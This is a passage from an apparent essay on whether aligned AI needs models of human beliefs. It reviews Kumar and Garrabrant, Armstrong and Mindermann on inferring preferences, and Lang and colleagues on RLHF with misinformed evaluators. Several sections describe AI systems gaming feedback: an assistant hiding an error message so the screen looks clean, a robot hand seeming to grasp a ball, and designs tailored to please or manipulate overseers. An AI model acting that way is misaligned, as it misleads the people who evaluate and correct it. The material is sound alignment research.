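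The owner, by then on a bus, has a false belief about her iron, like Sally's about her marble. The iron makes the belief harmless without representing it, and would switch off just the same if she knew it was on. Similarly, many cash machines return the card before they pay out, because people who already have their money tend to walk off without the card.

The machine claim is about representing what a person believes, and nothing inside the iron varies with that. The eight-minute setting does carry information about human forgetfulness, so one could call it a tiny model of people. But if the timer counted as a model of beliefs, so would a great many well-designed products, and the machine claim would be nearly empty.

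A stronger objection is that an iron is simple, while an assistant may need more than fixed defaults. The example therefore doesn't refute the claim that an aligned assistant needs a model of people's minds. It shows only that this claim doesn't follow from the claim that makers need a science of people, because research on people made the iron safer without giving it a model of anyone's beliefs.

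### A tutoring program

A pupil writes that 52 − 38 = 26. Researchers who studied children's arithmetic found that many errors like this come from consistently following a wrong rule, not from slips. Here the rule is "take the smaller digit from the larger one in each column". A tutoring program with a list of such rules can compare a pupil's answers with what each rule would produce. If it next sets 71 − 46 and she answers 35 instead of 25, that is good evidence that she is using the rule, and the program can choose a problem on which the rule gives an absurd result.

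This tutoring program has a model of what the pupil believes about subtraction because researchers discovered the rules and programmers typed them in. It shows that a science can lead to a machine model, but leaves open whether there are other ways to get one. The two claims seem to belong together perhaps because writing down a theory was, for decades, a standard way to give a program knowledge of anything. Someone who pictures AI in this way will naturally think that the theory has to come first.

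### A system kept away from human topics

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant propose that researchers put more effort into safe AI that does not model people at all. They use "human model" to include models of beliefs, learned stand-ins for human preferences or approval, and imitations of human thinking.

Their main reason is that a system's work is harder to check if the system models people. They imagine a very capable system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers first run it on invented cities, and the designs look good and come with sensible arguments. If the system has no model of people, the fact that a design looks good is fairly strong evidence that it is good. If the system models what people approve of, it may have designed the network to please the people checking it, at the expense of the passengers. Their judgment is then no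 longer independent of the process that produced the design.

Invented numbers make the point clearer. Suppose half of all candidate designs are good, and people approve 90% of the good ones. If b is the share of bad designs that they also approve, then

P(good, given approval) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × b).

If bad designs win approval only by accident, say 10% of the time, an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If the system's knowledge of people raises that rate to 90%, approval carries no information and the chance falls to 50%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying old tests. A high score is then weaker evidence of how well the student knows the subject.

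They grant that the problem doesn't disappear without human models, but they think the pressure behind it is weaker. Developers who find a flaw will rework the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a system whose flaws they can't see. This pressure acts on the system only when developers intervene, not throughout its search for designs.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a programming mistake flipped the sign of the objective, a system meant to satisfy human preferences would work to frustrate them, whereas a system meant to solve puzzles would only fail to solve them. A faulty system with a good psychological model could more easily hide its activity or manipulate its overseers. And if a system's objective includes things that people value, somebody could threaten those things to make it comply. Two further reasons to avoid human models are more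 speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. And a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop a part with its own goals, though they think human models make this only slightly more likely.

They raise most of the objections themselves. It is not obvious how a superhuman theorem prover would help bring about a future that people want. Explicit objectives usually leave out something people care about, and it is hard to see how a machine could make a vague request precise without modelling the person who made it. Modelling people may also be the best way to do many tasks well. And almost everything contains information about people, since a transit network is designed for passengers and even an abstract puzzle has traces of whoever set it.

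A further objection is that avoiding human models may mean giving up oversight of how a system reasons. If people judge only the system's results, their feedback need not contain much information about them, but if they also judge its reasoning, which they may want to do for safety, the feedback will contain a lot about what people consider good reasoning, and the system can learn it.

Still, AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, fits this cell of the table fairly well. It does what its users want without any model of their beliefs, and its designers needed no psychology to build it that way. If AlphaFold counts as aligned, both claims are false as statements about every AI system. Defenders of the claims will say they meant only systems that take instructions from people in everyday language, and Kumar and Garrabrant's list of difficulties supports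 this reply. As tasks become less like predicting protein shapes and more like managing a calendar, more of the specification has to come from what people want and believe. For such tasks, the industry mostly uses assistants trained on enormous amounts of human text, and Kumar and Garrabrant think that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to develop models of humans than one trained in a computer-generated virtual world.

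The "no science" half of this example is also open to some doubt. An independent check works only if people are decent judges of designs that nobody has tailored to them. They may be for a transit network but not for a long proof or a new material. If they aren't, the earlier worries about human supervision apply again, even though the system knows nothing about its supervisors.

### A theory that nobody can state

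One philosophical objection is that the secretary may have a theory of the mind that he cannot put into words. If so, he is not an example of someone who has a model of people's minds without a theory of them, and a defender of the science claim could say that researchers only need to write down what everyone already knows.

The view behind this objection is *theory-theory*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, theories of this type explain a psychological capacity by supposing that people have an internal theory of some domain, which may be tacit or explicit. Here the domain is other people, and the theory has laws that connect beliefs and desires with what people perceive and do. The usual comparison is with grammar. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, explains that adults can judge whether a sentence of their language is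 grammatical, and one possible explanation is that they use a grammar. They need not be aware of it, or even have the concepts needed to state it.

Theory-theorists disagree about where the theory comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes several versions. One places the theory in a special-purpose part of the mind, which may be inborn or may develop through culture, as reading does. Another, which the psychologist Alison Gopnik helped to develop, holds that children construct the theory from evidence, as scientists do, and add the concept of a false belief at around four. On Gopnik's view, the secretary was doing science before he started school. That would not satisfy the science claim, because engineers could not get a young child's theory from the child and build with it, even if the child had tested it.

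*Simulation theory*, the main rival, denies that people mostly rely on a theory. A chess player can guess his opponent's next move by imagining himself in her place and seeing what he would decide. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published an early version in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the basic idea: instead of storing general information about what makes people tick, "we just do the ticking for them". In Alvin Goldman's version, which Davies discusses at length, people feed pretended beliefs and desires into their own decision-making but don't act on the result. The prediction will be right if the other person's decision-making works the same way and starts from the same beliefs and desires. The predictor doesn't need to know how the process works.

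False-belief tests have not settled the dispute. Davies thinks each side can explain why three-year-olds fail them. Theory-theorists say that children's theory changes between roughly two and a half and four, and simulation theorists say that children's imagination becomes more flexible. A well-known argument against simulation starts from cases where people predict badly. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket asked about four times as much to sell it as people who had been handed one. Few of us would have predicted that, but we should have got it right if we predict by running our own decision-making on the case. A simulation theorist can answer that imagining having picked a ticket gives us a different starting point from actually having picked one. *Folk psychology simulation or tacit theory* (2011), reprinted in the philosopher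 Stephen Stich's collected papers, concludes that simulation theory is "very implausible" on the evidence then available. Mixed views are also possible. For instance, people might use simulation to come up with a guess and a tacit theory to evaluate it.

The objection fails whichever side is right. If simulation theory is correct, the secretary may have no theory of the woman's mind, and if theory-theory is correct, he has one that no researcher has read. Simulation theory does matter for machines for another reason, because it is reasonable to assume that two people make decisions in roughly the same way, but much less reasonable to assume this of a person and a language model. Hewson's proposal had this weakness because it made a system estimate other people's wants from its own.

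### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued more generally that skill can't always depend on prior theory. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he rejected the view that acting intelligently means first considering some truths and then applying them. People can consider truths well or badly, so if every intelligent act required earlier intelligent thinking, that thinking would require still earlier thinking, and so on. Ryle concludes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, that "it would be a logical impossibility for anyone ever to break into the circle".

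Suppose the secretary could read the woman's mind only by consulting a psychology textbook. He would have to decide which chapter applied to her, and to decide that well he would already need to understand something about her. Similarly, a psychologist who gives a child the Sally test has to notice whether the child is following the story, is bored or has misheard the question. Ordinary mind-reading can't in general depend on the science, because the science depends on it.

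Ryle said that knowing how is logically prior to knowing that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he denied that intelligence requires grasping truths or performing any specific inner act. Theory-theorists can accept the regress argument and still keep their view, because a tacit theory could help cause people's judgements without their stopping to consider it, as a grammar might.

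### From a tacit theory to an explicit one

If a tacit theory is only a cause, how could anyone know it is there? W. V. O. Quine objected to Noam Chomsky that many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour, so nothing seems to make it true that a speaker follows one set rather than another. Gareth Evans and Martin Davies answered that these sets of rules differ in what they imply about causes. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned all hundred separately, and another works them out from the twenty words. Both say the same things, but if the second speaker forgets what one name means, she loses ten sentences at once.

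The philosopher Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's version of this answer to language models. It places tacit knowledge between explicit rules, which someone could find written in a program, and mere conformity, where behaviour happens to match a rule. Davies set three conditions for it:

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
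- *Causal systematicity*: when several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism produces them all. A network that knows where the Eiffel Tower is would use one mechanism for every question about its location, and would not store each answer separately.
- *Syntactic structure*: inputs with related meanings have some property in common that sends them to the same mechanism.

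Davies thought neural networks failed the condition of syntactic structure because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee" produces two patterns of activity, with no identical part to trigger a single mechanism. Budding replies that similarity is enough. Language models represent related inputs as nearby points in a space of many dimensions, and this could send them through the same processing. Her evidence comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who found where a model seemed to store the location of the Eiffel Tower and changed the stored location. The model then answered differently worded questions in line with the change. When the new location was Berlin, for instance, it described a walk to the tower that went past the Brandenburg Gate. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. It is about landmarks, but the same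 kind of test could show whether a model uses one mechanism for false beliefs about marbles, meetings and irons, or has only learned many separate stories.

None of this gives anyone an explicit theory. Budding stresses that an observer can't read tacit rules directly off a network and has to interpret a good deal to find them. She also allows that a structure might guide a system's behaviour even if it can't, even in principle, be described in terms of meaning. Someone who has a tacit theory is not much better placed than an outside observer. English speakers have followed the rules of English grammar for centuries, and linguists are still working out what the rules are. One reason, according to Evans, is that a tacit rule mostly serves one task, while people can use a belief for many purposes. The secretary's tacit theory helps him understand his boss, but he can't consult it to program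 an assistant.

That is slightly too strong, because people can say quite a lot about minds if they have time to think. Most adults could tell you that someone who missed an announcement probably doesn't know what was in it. But people can say much less than they can do, and Langer's lottery-ticket study shows that what they say can also be wrong. A tacit theory is useful to science mainly as evidence. Linguists test their grammars against speakers' judgements, and researchers could likewise test theories of mind against a trained model's predictions about people, but somebody would still have to do that research.

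### Building without understanding

The simplest way to get from the machine claim to the science claim is to add the premise that people can build only what they understand. The forum post *Cognitive Science/Psychology As a Neglected Approach to AI Safety* relies on something like this premise when it assumes that developers would have to define human values formally and program them in. The premise is close to true of the tutoring program, because nobody could have typed in a rule for wrong subtraction that nobody had noticed.

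The premise is false for systems that learn, because training produces implicit models. There is evidence that language models keep track of people's beliefs at least some of the time, though no developer had to work out how they would do it. Similarly, bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive.

A defender could argue more narrowly that people can build something *reliable* only if they understand it. Training does sometimes produce a system that gets the right answers in the wrong way, like the classifier that used snow to recognise wolves. Budding describes a similar classifier, examined by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that recognised horses by a watermark on their pictures. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so its scores did not reveal the problem. But the developers needed a better way to check the classifier,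 not more knowledge of horses.

### Checking without understanding

The premise that people can *check* only what they understand is harder to dismiss. Training can produce a model of people's beliefs without anyone designing it, but someone still has to decide whether to rely on it.

Developers can check some of an assistant's inferences without a theory. If the assistant infers that the woman thinks her meeting is off, it can ask her, and developers can count how often such inferences turn out right. But many different rules can pass the same test. Budding describes a network that tells cats from dogs and might be using either the ears or the pupils. Nobody can tell which until it is shown an animal with a dog's ears and a cat's pupils. Similarly, an assistant might follow the rule that people are out of date about whatever is in their unread email. This rule would work well on most tests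 but fail on the woman in the example, who had read the email but misunderstood it. To include a case like hers in the test, developers have to know that people misread email they have opened.

Checking a model of people's beliefs requires some knowledge of how beliefs go wrong, and systematic research is a good way to get it. Developers could also look inside the model, as Meng and colleagues did with a fact about the Eiffel Tower. That work is mostly a science of machines, although it may borrow from psychology. Budding observes that people's ability to describe what a structure in a network represents depends partly on the concepts they have.

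The checking premise is still too weak to link the two claims. It implies at most that nobody can be *confident* that a system is aligned unless researchers have the science, which is weaker than the science claim. A trained assistant might treat its users as they would wish without anyone being able to show it. That difference may not reassure a developer who has to decide whether to release the assistant, and for that decision the premise does support the middle version of the science claim. It doesn't support the strong version, because a good set of test cases is far less than a complete theory of cognition. It also allows the research to come after the system is built, as long as it comes before people depend on the system.

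### Whether the science has to go into the machine

The machine claim follows from the science claim only if a science of people has to be inside the machine to be useful for alignment. The example of the iron already counts against this, and so do larger cases. Shi and colleagues suggested asking raters for their own judgement before they see an AI's advice, which changes the procedure but not the AI. A company could use research on fatigue to decide how long its raters work. Most of the programme Irving and Askell proposed is of this kind, since it aims to make human supervision more reliable.

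The premise is more plausible for an assistant that deals with one person's changing beliefs, because something has to apply the general findings to her on the spot. Suppose researchers discovered that people misread dates mostly when they read email on a phone. Developers could use this finding without giving the assistant a model of anyone's beliefs, by having it ask for confirmation whenever a cancellation comes from a phone. But the rule would annoy everyone who had read the date correctly, and each similar rule would add more needless requests. At some point it would be better for the assistant to work out who is mistaken. That is a good argument for giving the assistant a model of users' beliefs, but it rests on the variety of users' situations, and it would be just as strong if nobody had studied how people read email.

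## What mathematics says about inferring people's wishes from their behaviour

To work out which users are mistaken, an assistant has to infer what they want from what they do. Researchers call the general task *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, and the inverse task looks for the reward function behind given behaviour. People don't always do what is best for them, so anyone who wants to learn their wishes from their actions needs some view about how they go wrong. A theorem from 2017 shows that observation alone cannot supply this view. A framework from 2025 deals with a narrower case, in which people give feedback on an AI system while holding false beliefs about what it did, and shows when a model of those beliefs is enough to recover what they want.

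### Salad and cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The *planner* p is whatever turns those scores into behaviour, including the person's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Together they produce a policy π, which lists what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are a *compatible pair* for a policy if

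p(R) = π.

The observer must infer the right pair from the policy. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn by watching.

Suppose a man in a canteen always picks salad over cake. At least three pairs fit:

- He is a greedy chooser who likes salad. Salad scores 1, cake scores 0, and he takes whatever scores highest.
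- He is a perverse chooser who dislikes salad. Salad scores −1, cake scores 0, and he takes whatever scores lowest.
- He is a creature of habit who wants nothing. Both score 0, and he would take the salad whatever the scores were.

All three explanations predict his lunches perfectly, but they differ on what a kind colleague should bring him on his birthday. The greedy chooser would want salad, the perverse one would want cake, and the creature of habit wouldn't care.

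The paper's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof uses the creature of habit, a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the given policy. Since this planner turns every reward function into that policy, what the man does is compatible with his wanting salad, cake or anything else. The theorem's other half is that any planner capable of producing the policy does so for some reward function, so behaviour doesn't reveal much about the planner either.

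Asking the man what he likes doesn't solve this problem, because the policy covers every situation, including being asked. If he answers "salad", that answer is part of the policy, and a sufficiently perverse chooser would give the same one.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how large the loss could be. Suppose an assistant has to order a man's lunch without knowing his reward function. If it always orders salad, he may score salad at −1 and cake at 1, and he then loses 2 points compared with cake, the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, the expected loss is 1, and no other rule guarantees less. In general, the theorem shows that whatever a system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

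The usual formula for RLHF avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. It assumes that raters' mistakes are random, which researchers call *Boltzmann rationality*. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that if this assumption holds and raters see everything the system does, enough comparisons determine the value of every course of action, up to a constant that doesn't affect which is best. But a perverse rater who values answer A two points *lower* than answer B, and who tends to pick the answer they value less, would choose A just as often as an ordinary rater who values it two points higher. The conclusion that A is better than B therefore comes partly from the formula's assumption about people, though hardly anyone would dispute that assumption in this case.

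### Why simplicity doesn't help

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't rule out the perverse chooser. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function reproduces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three odd pairs come close to this minimum. To describe the greedy chooser, a programmer could take the policy and add two lines, one that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and one that picks the highest score. The perverse chooser needs little more than two extra minus signs, and the creature of habit needs only the policy and a reward of zero.

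A sensible description is probably longer. Perhaps the man prefers the taste of cake, wants to lose weight and is slightly more afraid of his doctor than he needs to be. A full account must state how strong each of these is in every situation. The policy doesn't contain much of that information, because slightly less fear and a slightly stronger wish to lose weight would lead to the same lunches. To use invented numbers, the policy might take 1,000,000 bits to write down, the odd pairs 1,000,100 and the sensible pair 1,010,000. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, so the sensible pair would have almost no chance.

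Armstrong and Mindermann call this last step a conjecture and give several kinds of evidence for it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a person has to get the sizes of such effects right. People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about the rational choice and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any account of the man's lunches would therefore contain information about whoever wrote it. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule for inferring wants from behaviour, and haven't found one that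 others accept.

Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity alone can't identify what the man wants, because reversing both parts of the sensible pair gives another that fits his behaviour and is hardly longer to describe. The reversed pair describes someone who wants the opposite of everything the man wants, but whose planning errors make him behave identically. In symbols, −p is the planner for which −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

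The argument does depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character and everything else is extremely long, but only if one already knew that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this makes no real difference. Another repair they consider is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three odd pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as a man who chooses greedily at lunch and acts out of habit at dinner.

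### What the theorem means for the two claims

Training is very good at producing systems that predict, but the theorem implies that a system could predict everything a person will do and still have no information about what would be good for them. Such a system would satisfy Cuzzolin's broad definition of theory of mind.

In the calendar example, the woman may have asked to clear her afternoon because she wants to keep her client and believes the meeting is off, or because she knows the meeting is on and would be glad to lose the client. Her belief is part of the planner, so an assistant that infers her wants from her request will get them wrong if it assumes a planner that leaves out false beliefs. This supports the machine claim, but only for systems that infer people's wants from their behaviour, in situations where people are often mistaken. The argument doesn't apply to AlphaFold or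 the iron, which don't infer anyone's wants, or to an assistant that follows a fixed rule about asking first.

The theorem is a problem for the strong version of the science claim. People who want a complete theory of cognition before alignment work begins presumably expect that theory to show what people value, but a theory that only predicts behaviour is compatible with every reward function. It lacks *normative assumptions*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Psychologists can watch the man take the salad any number of times, but they can't conclude that he is making a mistake unless they have already assumed something about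 what a mistake would be.

A science of the mind, however, can study how people make decisions as well as how they behave. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which only an unlikely pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants his affection, has concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose, and calls to flatter him. The same action fits two exactly opposite reward functions. Someone who could see how Alice reached her decision could tell what she wanted by whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour.

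That gives neuroscience a possible role, but only if researchers know what the parts of the procedure stand for. A variable in a computer program might be called "probability of winning", although even then the name could mislead. Nothing in a brain has a label, so researchers would have to decide which states count as estimates and which as wants. At most, looking inside can narrow down the options, given some assumptions about what the parts mean.

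The AI researcher Paul Christiano isolates the same difficulty in what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers even this version wide open.

Christiano also argues that a perfectly accurate model of an expert would reproduce the expert's mistakes. A system that is supposed to do better has to know which parts of the expert's behaviour to drop, so the model of errors is "the main affair". In narrow tasks, such as driving, people are close enough to rational for a simple model of error to work. He doubts that it will work for designing a city or running a company. He can imagine progress in cognitive science providing an answer, but thinks it more likely to show that the question "wasn't well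 defined". In that case, the research could be completed without giving engineers a reward function. One commenter on his post suggests that when someone's preference is unclear, a system could protect the person's ability to choose, which is roughly what the calendar assistant does when it asks.

Knowing what people want wouldn't be enough to align an AI. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees that they buy the products, and concludes that they like them. The purchases are consistent with that conclusion, but also with the advertisements having led people to act against wants that never changed. Even a system with the correct reward function could often increase a person's score by taking decisions away from them, since people are imperfect at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics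 doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination. Developers would also need normative assumptions about how a system may treat people.

### Assumptions that people share

People guess what others want all the time, and their guesses often agree. If a man in a queue sighs as he passes the cake, most of the others will think he would have liked some. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and, because their theorem also applies to human observers, infer that people must share some normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

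Simulation theory suggests where some of these assumptions could come from. Someone who predicts other people by running her own decision-making assumes that they work much as she does, which rules out the perverse chooser. Developers can also write such an assumption into a program. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues describe a system that can infer an agent's goal even when the agent pursues it badly. The system assumes that the agent has a limited ability to plan and alternates between planning and acting, which is far short of a theory of human cognition.

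A more ambitious reply is that a learning system could absorb people's assumptions without anyone writing them down. Language models train on novels, advice columns and arguments about what somebody really wanted. A writer who describes the man's sigh may well also mention that he was on a diet.

Remarks such as "he obviously wanted the cake" are themselves behaviour, and an observer with no normative assumptions need not take them as evidence of what the man wanted. To use them as evidence, the developers or the training process must in effect treat people's judgements about wants as roughly right. That is a normative assumption, but a modest one. Developers can make it without cognitive science, and already do whenever they ask raters which of two answers is better.

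The theorem therefore shows that suitable assumptions would have to come from something besides the record of behaviour and a general preference for simplicity. It doesn't rule out training a system that has them. The assumptions might come from the design of the network, the training signal, or a decision to trust certain kinds of statement. A child presumably inherits some of them.

It is harder to know whether a system has absorbed the *right* assumptions. A model might report what most people would say the man wanted without using that information when it orders his lunch. It would also tend to pick up the assumptions of whoever wrote its training text, and the studies of Americans and Indians suggest that such assumptions aren't universal. People probably agree most in familiar cases like lunch, and they may have no shared judgement about what a company's founder would want if she understood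 a strategy that only the machine understands, the sort of case that worries Christiano.

### Evaluators who are wrong about what happened

Lang and colleagues study a more tractable problem. They assume that evaluators are Boltzmann-rational, which settles most of what Armstrong and Mindermann leave open, but they drop the assumption that evaluators see everything the AI does. In their example, an assistant tries to install software by typing commands and fails. It can leave the error message on the screen or redirect it so that nobody sees it. If the screen is clean, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or did nothing.

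Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −4 to her and an untouched computer 0. If she sees the error, she values the result at −4. If the screen is clean, she thinks there is a 75% chance that the assistant did nothing, so she values the result at

0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−4) = −1.

She will prefer the clean screen about 95% of the time under the usual formula. Standard RLHF treats this preference as a response to what the assistant did, so it learns that hiding an error is three points better than showing it, even though the installation failed in both cases.

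Lang and colleagues prove that, when what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees, RLHF with unlimited data favours the systems that look best to the evaluator. If such a system isn't actually the best, it has at least one of two faults. *Deceptive inflation* means that the evaluator overrates it more than she would overrate the best system. *Overjustification* means that it sacrifices real value to make its good work more visible, for example by filling the log with needless detail. Other researchers have since found deceptive inflation in language models.

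If the evaluator were an ideal reasoner and knew exactly how often the assistant hides errors, her feedback would be right on average even if she never looked at the screen. But then there would be little point in asking her to evaluate the assistant.

A more realistic remedy is to give the learning method a *human belief model*, a formal description of what the evaluator believes the AI did. If the method is given the 75% figure, it can calculate that her score of −1 for a clean screen is what to expect from someone who values a failed installation at −4. Lang and colleagues found in small proof-of-concept experiments that accounting for what evaluators could see improved the results. They also show that in some cases the feedback leaves an ambiguity that more feedback of the same kind can't remove, even if the belief model is perfectly accurate.

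### The robot hand

Lang and colleagues' model requires a probability for every possible sequence of events. People don't think like this, and nobody could write out such a list for a realistic task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people judge behaviour by its *features*, general properties such as "the code is simple" or "the story is scary". Each feature i has a value R_i to the evaluator. If λ_i is how strongly the feature is present in what the AI did, the true value of the behaviour is

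G = Σ λ_i R_i.

The evaluator may be wrong about the features. Her *feature belief* ε_i is how strongly she believes feature i to be present, given what she has seen, and her score is

G_O = Σ ε_i R_i.

The values R_i are the same in both formulas. If a learning method is given her feature beliefs, it can infer these values from her scores and then apply them to what the AI really did.

Lang and Forré give an example from an early RLHF experiment. An AI was supposed to learn to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand, and evaluators judged its attempts from videos. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared in the video to be holding it, so the evaluators rewarded the AI.

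To see how a belief model would help, suppose that two features matter, "grasped" and "near", and that their values to the evaluator are 10 and 1. The learning method doesn't know these values. A front camera shows her the hand hovering before the ball. She believes that it is both near and grasping, so she gives it a score of 11. Standard RLHF would conclude that hovering is worth 11. A method that knows what she believes concludes only that

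grasped + near = 11.

This fixes the value of a real grasp, which has both features, at 11, but the value of hovering could still be anything. The two features could be worth 10 and 1, 1 and 10, or 0 and 11, and in the last case the hand would have no reason to close its fingers. Lang and Forré call the set of remaining differences between the possible assignments of values the *ambiguity*. More videos from the front camera won't reduce it if she always believes the same thing about them.

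If we add a side camera, she can see the gap between the hand and the ball. She then believes only that the hand is near, and gives a score of 1. So "near" is worth 1, and "grasped" must be worth 10. The method now has the right values, even though she was wrong about the front view and nobody corrected her.

A belief model is *complete* if the ambiguity disappears. Lang and Forré's Theorem 2.11 shows that this happens if, for everything the AI could do, the true list of feature strengths is a weighted sum of lists that the evaluator believes on some occasion. Each list here has the form (grasped, near). With only the front camera, the one list she ever believes is (1, 1), and no multiple of it equals (0, 1), the true list for hovering. With the side camera she also believes (0, 1), and weighted sums of the two lists give every possible list. The condition is also necessary if researchers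 know nothing about the values in advance.

The calculation assumes that she gives numerical scores. If she only compares videos, as in ordinary RLHF, the two views reveal the difference between 11 and 1, which is the value of "grasped". Finding the value of "near" would require a third video, such as one where the hand is nowhere close to the ball.

In another example, an evaluator checks code. If she never notices a security vulnerability in the code she sees, her feedback is consistent with her wanting vulnerabilities, and a system might learn to add them. Noticing one in a single example can be enough to determine how she values vulnerabilities, even if she misses them elsewhere. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to understand everything, but somebody has to know which vulnerabilities she noticed.

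Assumptions about a person's values can sometimes replace missing observations. Lang and Forré describe a small grid in which a hand can press a button and the evaluator sees the scene only from below. If the method lets pressing have any value, her feedback is consistent with rewarding a press in one position and penalising it in the mirror-image position. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by assuming that she doesn't care which way round the scene is.

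This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Lang and Forré make the strong normative assumption that an evaluator's score is the value of what she believes happened. An evaluator who gave high scores to behaviour she disliked would mislead their method completely. They add that once researchers have made this assumption, a model of the evaluator's beliefs can be enough to work out her values, without a theory of how she came to have those beliefs.

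### Belief models that nobody has to write down

In practice, researchers don't know which features an evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a different belief model would work just as well. They say that one model *covers* a second if, for any values in the second, the first has values that give the same true value to everything the AI could do and the same score to everything the evaluator could see.

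Suppose the researchers describe the robot hand in terms of "holding the ball" and "near the ball but not holding it", while the evaluator thinks in terms of "grasped" and "near". In their model, she believes from the front that the hand is holding the ball, and from the side that it is near but not holding it. Giving 11 for holding and 1 for being near without holding leads to the right score for anything the hand does. The new model covers the evaluator's own because a linear translation connects them, in which "grasped" is the same as "holding" and "near" is the sum of the two new features. The translation also turns the beliefs in the new model into the beliefs she has.

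According to their Theorem 3.2, if a model covers the true one and is complete, any values in it that reproduce the evaluator's feedback also give the correct value to everything the AI does. A translation between the two models has to exist, but the researchers don't have to find it. However, a covering model can leave more ambiguity than the true one, so it may need more varied observations to be complete.

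Lang and Forré propose using a *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad data, as the covering model. The activity inside the network would serve as the list of features. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on what the evaluator saw, and treat its internal activity as a stand-in for her beliefs.
2. Find a weight for each internal feature, so that the weighted sum reproduces her scores.
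3. Run the network on the complete record of what the AI did, and use the same weights to score it.

For the robot hand, the network would get the evaluator's videos in the first step and the simulation's full state in the third. The proposal relies on earlier research that found linear maps from language models' internal activity to concepts people recognise.

The first step is the difficult one, because the stand-in must miss whatever the evaluator misses. This is easiest when she goes wrong only because she lacks information, since a network given only the front video also lacks the information about the gap. The code example is harder because the evaluator has all the code but overlooks the vulnerability, which a more capable network might register. Lang and Forré suggest instructing the network to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier,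 less capable version from its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A network told to imitate an evaluator might write what she would write while its internal activity still registered the vulnerability.

The proposal would spare researchers from having to list people's concepts or explain how people form beliefs. They would still need to know several things about the evaluators:

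- whether the network has the same blind spots as they do
- whether they sometimes notice every kind of fault that matters
- whether their scores really reflect what they believe happened.

These questions are about particular people doing a particular task, and researchers could answer many of them by testing evaluators on examples where the truth is known. The middle version of the science claim requires this kind of knowledge. Other theorems and experiments address how accurate it has to be.

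The proposal gives less support than its title might suggest to the claim that an aligned AI needs a model of people's minds. The model of the evaluator's beliefs is used during training to help interpret her feedback. The trained robot hand only needs to grasp the ball and doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs. An assistant whose task depends on its user's beliefs would have to represent them, but that requirement would come from the task.

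As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the full proposal. The experiments by Lang and colleagues came before it and didn't use a foundation model as the belief model. Lang and Forré suggest starting with artificial evaluators whose features and beliefs the researchers specify, in environments small enough to calculate the ambiguity exactly. They also suggest comparing the method with ordinary RLHF at different levels of visibility. Good results with artificial evaluators would show that the method can recover values when the network's stand-in for the evaluators' beliefs is accurate. Tests with real people would still be needed to find out whether a network can have the same blind spots as they do.

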